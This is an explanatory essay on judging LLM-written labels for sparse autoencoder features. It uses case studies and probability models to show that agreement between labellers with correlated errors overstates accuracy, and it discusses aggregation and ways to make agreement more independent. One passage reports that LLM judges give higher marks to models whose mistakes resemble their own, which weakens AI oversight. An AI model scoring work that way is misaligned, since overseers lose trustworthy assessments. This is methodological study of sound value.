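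| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on the scores, with no expert | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier's decisions included | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |
| One expert, features judged by hand only | 0.60 to 0.65 |

Little of the rise in score from about 0.40 to 0.62 came from agreement among the experts. The reference set contains only features that at least one expert judged by hand, so pooling all three experts replaced every classifier decision with a human one. Counted over the three experts' sessions, these replacements produced a net gain of 158 correct categories, while majority voting produced a net gain of 9. The pooled score is no better than each expert's score on the features they had examined.

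The fixed thresholds identified only 10 percent of the features that the reference set counts as noisy and put 58 percent of them under "well explained", while the experts identified 67 to 87 percent. The experts did worse at recognizing well-explained features, finding 55 to 75 percent of them compared with 84 percent for the thresholds. So a label can score reasonably well even when a person who reads the passages can't find any pattern in them. This may be why the experts paid the scores little attention. Two largely ignored them, and the third consulted them without ever changing a decision as a result.

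Kim and colleagues use the consensus score among the explainers as one of the inputs to the classifier and show the matching phrases to the experts, but they don't report whether features with high consensus were more often well explained. The reference set would allow a rough check, but it would be partly circular because the evidence used to make the reference set included the consensus.

### Reading the consensus before the passages

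One of Kim and colleagues' three experts, P2, usually read the explainers' consensus before looking at the passages. For feature 10361, the consensus was "missing". P2 found few passages that matched and decided that the labels needed revision. On looking more closely, P2 noticed that the idea appeared in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to "well explained". P2 reversed two other decisions in the same way.

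Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning the first answer a person sees influences how they interpret the evidence. The other two experts formed their own ideas from the passages before reading the consensus, and showed no such reversals. For one feature, P1 couldn't find a pattern and borrowed "careful examination of records" from the consensus, then rejected it when the passages didn't fit.

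It isn't clear which of P2's verdicts the anchor distorted. P2 may first have looked too literally for the word "missing" and later corrected the mistake. Or having already read "missing" may have biased the second verdict by making P2 too ready to accept "citation omitted" as a match. The case study doesn't provide enough evidence to decide, because it has only three reversals, all by one person, and no comparison in which the same expert worked in the other order. Either way, P2's judgment of these labels wasn't independent of the explainers. Kim and colleagues recommend that people examine the passages first and use the consensus only as a check.

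### One label for two features

Sometimes a single label fits two features. P1 found one feature that responded to words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that responded only to "state". The first apparently covered every word beginning with "sta" except "state", with no obvious reason for the exception. P1 classified the pair as incoherent splitting.

Neither feature looks faulty on its own. "References to 'state'" is an accurate label for the second feature, and three explainers could agree that the first responds to words beginning with "sta". The "sta" label would score well too, because random test passages would seldom contain "state". But it also fits every passage that activates the second feature. Kim and colleagues note that the problem became visible only when P1 read the two features' passages side by side.

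Someone who searches the labels for "words beginning with 'sta'" finds one feature and may assume it handles all such words. This is the opposite of the problem with *planting date* and *sowing date*, where one subject has two names.

Split features also complicate the baseline for label similarity. If a random pair contains two halves of the same concept, their labels may be as similar as two labels for a single feature. The three experts identified only 57, 18 and 42 of the 16,384 features as split, which would hardly affect an average over random pairs. The true number may be higher, since the experts found only 23 to 44 percent of the split features in the reference set.

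### Features that don't come back

A different training run might have divided the "sta" words differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied how much this happens by training 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in their random starting values.

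They matched features by direction, not by label. Each feature has a direction that it contributes when the SAE rebuilds the model's activations, and a feature counts as reappearing in another run if that run has a feature whose direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. If a feature reappears in $X$ of the other 95 runs, its reappearance rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{X}{95}$$

The average rate was about 0.75. About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5 percent. The exact shares depend on the threshold of 0.7 and the type of SAE. One older type had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8 percent of features were still unstable after ten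 billion tokens.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones. This seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's finding that most of the 50 most important GPT-2 features had no match in a second run. The two results may be compatible, because Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of unstable features, which could easily miss a few very important ones.

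The labels of stable and unstable features, which Qwen3-32B wrote and scored, also differ. Among labels with a detection score above 0.7, 38.9 percent of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3 percent for stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of these labels for unstable features and 32.0 percent for stable ones. A typical unstable feature was for words starting with "wr", and a typical stable one was for the phrase "no longer" and similar expressions. Stable features were also about 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect detection score.

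GPT-5 could tell stable and unstable features apart from their labels alone with 88 percent accuracy, on a test with 50 of each. This accuracy would be less useful in practice, because stable features are far more common. Among the features whose labels were good enough for the word counts, 6,547 were stable and 1,020 were unstable. If GPT-5 were right 88 percent of the time about each kind, only about 53 percent of the features it called unstable would actually be unstable.

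Unstable features aren't just noise, however, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that those from different runs occupy much the same region of the model's activation space, even though their individual directions differ. Two maps can similarly cover the same ground with grids drawn at different angles, so that they share no lines. In an artificial dataset where 20 of 100 known features shared a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while the 20 reappeared at a rate of only about 0.25.

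For such features, two explainers could agree completely on a correct label for a unit that hardly any other training run would produce. A good score doesn't rule this out. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still receive labels with high detection scores, but few of the features reappeared from one run to the next.

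## When labellers agree, how likely is the label to be right?

When two labellers who are each right 60 percent of the time agree, their shared label can be almost certain to be right, or hardly more reliable than either labeller's own. In a small probability model, the difference depends on how often they make the same mistake.

### Independent errors

Suppose each feature has one right label and ten plausible wrong ones. Each labeller is right 60 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and every wrong label is equally likely. They can agree in two ways. Both are right with probability

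$$0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$$

Both are wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and the second labeller then has a one-in-ten chance of choosing the same wrong label as the first:

$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times \frac{1}{10} = 0.016$$

They therefore agree on 37.6 percent of features, and the share of agreed labels that are right is

$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.016} = 0.957$$

Agreement raises the chance that a label is right from 60 to 96 percent. There is one right label and ten wrong ones, so two labellers who are both wrong seldom choose the same label. With a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so an agreed answer would be right only 69 percent of the time (0.36/0.52).

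### Misleading examples

Now suppose that on 30 percent of features the examples lead both labellers to the same wrong label. This could have happened with the feature for "buff" and "Buffy", whose strongest examples suggested that it was about things that separate or protect.

If each labeller is still right 60 percent of the time overall, all the right labels must come from the other 70 percent of features. On those, each labeller is right with probability 0.6/0.7, or 0.857, and wrong with probability 0.143. If their errors there are independent and evenly spread, they agree in three ways:

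- the examples mislead both: 0.3000
- both are right: 0.7 × 0.857² = 0.5143
- both choose the same wrong label by chance: 0.7 × 0.143² × 1/10 = 0.0014

These add up to 0.8157, so the labellers now agree on 82 percent of features. The share of agreed labels that are right is

$$\frac{0.5143}{0.8157} = 0.63$$

Agreement rose partly because the labellers now make the same mistake on 30.1 percent of features, up from 1.6 percent. They also agree on the right label more often, on 51 percent of features instead of 36, because most of their errors fall on the same features. The number of right agreements for every wrong one fell from 22.5 to 1.7. Learning that a second labeller agrees now raises the chance that a label is right only from 60 to 63 percent.

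The same calculation works for other amounts of misleading material:

| Features with misleading examples | Labellers agree | Agreed label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.6% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| 30% | 81.6% | 63.0% |
| 40% | 100% | 60.0% |

Even at 10 percent, agreement is much weaker evidence that a label is right. At 40 percent the labellers share every error, so they always agree and their agreement is worthless as evidence. Someone who measures only consistency sees only the middle column, which seems to show improvement. Cooper warned of much the same problem in indexing.

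### Why explainers might share errors

The most obvious cause is that explainers often read the same passages. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this kind of problem to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at the filings or weighing them doesn't reveal which is which, but a magnet does. If every passage contains the word "buffer", the passages fit both "things that protect" and "words beginning with 'buff'", and reading them more carefully can't show which label is right. If two explainers both write "things that protect", their agreement shows only that they both find that label more natural.

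Explainers are also trained on similar text, so they probably associate the same ideas with the same words. They often work from the same prompt, too. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, wrote 20 prompts that gave the same instruction in different words, and had GPT-4o mini use each of them to sort 500 questions by the type of answer they called for. Accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 percent. If a badly worded prompt can lower one model's accuracy that much, two explainers that share it may well be wrong about the same features.

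Finally, models may fall back on the same familiar answer when they are unsure. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine language models judged whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. On items that all nine got wrong, 51 percent of the errors were answers of "contradiction", though that was the right answer for only 16.5 percent of items. The equivalent for feature labels might be a phrase such as "formal or technical writing", which fits many passages. Tests on random passages do little to discourage overly broad labels, so this habit could easily persist.

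### How often language models make the same mistake

Explainers can share errors in two respects: they can go wrong on the same features, and they can choose the same wrong label when they do. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the second for multiple-choice questions. They used models' answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

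| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Wrong answers that matched | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Some of the excess agreement arises simply because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. But a tempting wrong label would also lead explainers to agree.

On Helm, two models from the same company matched about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. In the same regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a company (7 points) or an architecture (8 points) mattered more than accuracy (5 points). On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time,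 although Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Accurate models often agree simply because they are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure, CAPA, that adjusts for this. It works like Cohen's kappa, except that the expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, and the observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities the models give to each option. CAPA is 0 for independent models and rises as models' mistakes become more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher for more capable models. Harder questions increased it only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend.

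Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A scorer that resembles the explainer could overrate the explainer's labels for the same reason. A good score would then partly reflect agreement between similar models.

Kohli's nine models came from seven companies, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean that they erred on the same items no more often than by chance. A standard formula from survey statistics turns this into an effective number of independent judges:

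$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} = 2.2$$

All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 91 percent of these. If their errors had been independent, almost every unanimous answer would have been right. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right 63 percent of the time. Unanimity was therefore informative, but much less so than nine independent votes would have been. The answer key is open to question on items that divided the 100 people, but the models also shared many errors on items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

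Newer and more accurate models share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. They were right about 92 percent of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two judges with accuracy $a$ and error correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong is

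$$(1-a)^2+\rho\,a(1-a) = 0.0064+0.0412 = 0.048$$

The chance that both judges are right is 0.92² + 0.0412, or 0.888. An agreed answer is therefore right about 95 percent of the time (0.888/0.936), compared with 99 percent if the errors were independent. This is only about three points higher than the 92 percent accuracy of one judge alone.

No one appears to have measured these quantities for explainers, but a rough calculation is possible. If two labellers are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors have Kohli's correlation of 0.39, both are right on 45 percent of features and both are wrong on 25 percent. If their wrong labels match 42 to 60 percent of the time, as the wrong answers on the two leaderboards did, an agreed label is right 75 to 81 percent of the time. This estimate combines results from different tasks, and free-text labels can be wrong in many more ways than multiple-choice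 answers can. Still, it is probably a better guess than either 96 or 63 percent.

Averages over pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in one group were wrong together on 3.3 percent of questions, far more often than the correlations between pairs predicted. Restricting the group to one model per provider didn't remove the discrepancy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent.

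Models sometimes appear to share an error because the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, and traced one case of strong agreement on a "wrong" answer to a flaw in the test. Such flaws probably account for only part of the correlation between models' errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a set of estimation problems, removing the 5.5 percent of items with suspect answers changed the models' average shared error by only about 5 percent.

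### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A researcher who knew each labeller's accuracy could give more weight to the more accurate ones. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They wrote about patient records, but the method works for any question with a fixed set of answers. It can't handle free-text labels directly, so labellers would have to answer a question like "Does this label fit this feature?"

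The simplest case shows why this is possible. Three labellers, A, B and C, answer yes-or-no questions. Their errors are independent, and each labeller is equally accurate whether the right answer is yes or no. If $P_{AB}$ is how often A and B agree, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are their accuracies, then

$$2P_{AB}-1 = (2a_A-1)(2a_B-1)$$

Suppose A and B agree 74 percent of the time, A and C 66 percent, and B and C 62 percent. The left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third cancels out B and C:

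$$(2a_A-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

So $2a_A-1$ is 0.8, which means A is right 90 percent of the time, assuming A does better than guessing. The same calculation gives 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C. The most accurate labeller agrees most with the others, because independent labellers agree mostly when they are both right.

Dawid and Skene's full method allows for more answers and for labellers who confuse some answers more than others. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, the documentation for a program that implements it, describes two alternating steps. Using the current estimates of the error rates, the program calculates the probability of each possible answer to every question:

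$$\Pr(\text{answer } c) \propto p_c \prod_w e^w[y^w, c]$$

Here $p_c$ is how common answer $c$ is, and $e^w[y^w, c]$ is how often labeller $w$ gives the response $y^w$ when the truth is $c$. The program then uses these probabilities as a provisional answer key to re-estimate the error rates. It repeats both steps, usually until the estimates stop changing.

Now suppose that B and C are two explainers with identical habits. Each is right 70 percent of the time, and they always give the same answer. A is still right 90 percent of the time and errs independently of them, so A agrees with each of them 66 percent of the time. The left-hand sides are now 0.32, 0.32 and 1:

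$$(2a_A-1)^2 = \frac{0.32\times 0.32}{1} = 0.102 \qquad (2a_B-1)^2 = \frac{0.32\times 1}{0.32} = 1$$

By this calculation, A is right 66 percent of the time, and B and C are always right. But A is actually the best labeller, and scores lower because the calculation counts the habits B and C share as correct. More data wouldn't help, because two perfect labellers and a mediocre one would produce exactly the same agreement rates.

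Knowing each labeller's true error rates isn't enough either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives a constructed example with three judges, in which two tend to vote together. For one pattern of votes, a calculation that uses the correct error rates but assumes independent errors gives "yes" a probability of 97 percent, when the true probability is 4 percent. The example is extreme because the two linked judges are usually wrong, but it shows how much the answer can depend on the links between judges.

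The losses are smaller in practice. On one of Kohli's four datasets, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for a plain majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on another dataset and about the same on the other two.

Researchers can instead try to model the links between labellers. Balasubramanian and colleagues did this with six language models on three tasks and reached accuracies of 90, 79 and 68 percent, compared with 82, 72 and 61 percent for a weighted vote that assumed independence. But Hossain and colleagues' method for discounting votes from judges with correlated errors did no better than a plain majority on eight factuality datasets. Such methods may be worth trying, but they can't recover a right answer when every labeller is wrong and the votes contain no sign of it.

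### What disagreement can mean

In both models, when two labellers disagree, one of them is usually right, though the disagreement doesn't show which. With independent errors, one is right in 77 percent of disagreements (0.48/0.624). In the model where 30 percent of features have misleading examples, the figure is 93 percent. Misleading examples always produce agreement in that model, so a disagreement means that the examples were sound.

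The model also assumes that each feature has exactly one right label, which real features needn't have. Two explainers may differ because one is wrong, because the feature has several meanings, or because both labels are true at different levels of detail. They may also have been guessing at a feature with no coherent pattern. Checking both labels against a fresh sample of activating passages should help to separate these cases. With 100 invented passages, the results might be:

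| Situation | First label fits | Second label fits | Both fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label is wrong | "court citations": 90 | "recipes": 3 | 0 |
| Several meanings | "court citations": 52 | "baseball scores": 45 | 1 |
| Different levels of detail | "law": 96 | "court citations": 93 | 93 |
| No coherent pattern | "recipes": 4 | "travel": 6 | 0 |

If the feature has several meanings, the two labels together cover nearly all the activating passages, but neither does alone, so a better label would combine them. If the labels differ in how specific they are, the activating passages can't show which is better, but legal passages without citations can, as in the earlier test of the label "legal text".

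Kim and colleagues, who built the DECODE system, suggest that a label with a high detection score and a low fuzzing score probably identifies the general context but not which words matter.

Swapping examples can also show why labels differ. Suppose two explainers see different sets of passages for the same feature, and one writes "court citations" while the other writes "baseball scores". If they swap passages and their labels switch too, the difference came from the passages, and the feature may well have two meanings. If each repeats its own label, the difference came from the explainers' habits.

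### How to make agreement more informative

Giving each explainer a different random sample of passages addresses the most direct cause of shared error. Suppose each sample still has a 30 percent chance of misleading its reader, but independently of the other sample. In the worst case, all misleading samples for a feature suggest the same wrong label. The labellers then agree on 46 percent of features, and an agreed label is right 79 percent of the time. If misleading samples suggest different wrong labels at random, agreement returns to 38 percent and the accuracy of agreed labels to 96 percent. In both cases consistency is well below the earlier 82 percent, but agreement is much better evidence that a label is right.

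The samples should come from the whole range of activation, and preferably from more than one text collection, since two samples of court judgments would both miss a feature's response to baseball.

Using a second model is much better than running one model twice. On the estimation problems, errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two attempts by the same model and 0.59 between different models. Choosing the second model from another company is easy to try, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors, and the evidence that it helps is mixed. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the correlation was 0.67 within model families and 0.53 across them. Kohli found a smaller difference, about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM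 Fact-Checking?* (2026) found no benefit from adding a checker from another family.

Pairing models of different ability seems to help more. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, but the small models were right only 66 percent of the time. By the formula above, adapted for unequal accuracies, an answer on which a leading model and a small one agree is right about 94 percent of the time, almost the same as for two leading models. The lower error correlation roughly offsets the small model's lower accuracy, but the pair agrees on only about 65 percent of items, compared with 94 percent for two leading models.

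People are another source of independent opinions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors in forecasts by three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Even a few human labels, written from the passages alone, might therefore add more than several extra explainers.

Every labeller should finish before seeing anyone else's label. Suppose the second labeller copies the first labeller's answer half of the time and otherwise works independently. Each is still right 60 percent of the time, but they agree on 69 percent of features, and an agreed label is right only 70 percent of the time. Anchoring, which may have affected one DECODE user, is a milder form of copying.

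There is less evidence that varying the prompt makes different models' errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that judges prompted in different styles shared errors as often as judges prompted in the same style. When Kohli asked all nine models to reason step by step, their error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. But varying the prompt does reduce errors that come from the wording. In Liu's study, a majority vote over ten prompts raised accuracy by about 9 percent compared with a single prompt.

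None of these precautions shows how independent a particular set of explainers is. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on about 100 examples with trusted answers. Ordinary features have no trusted labels, but a researcher could count how often two explainers give the same wrong label for units whose function is already known, such as those Oikarinen and colleagues used. The result might not apply to SAE features, which are often harder to describe.
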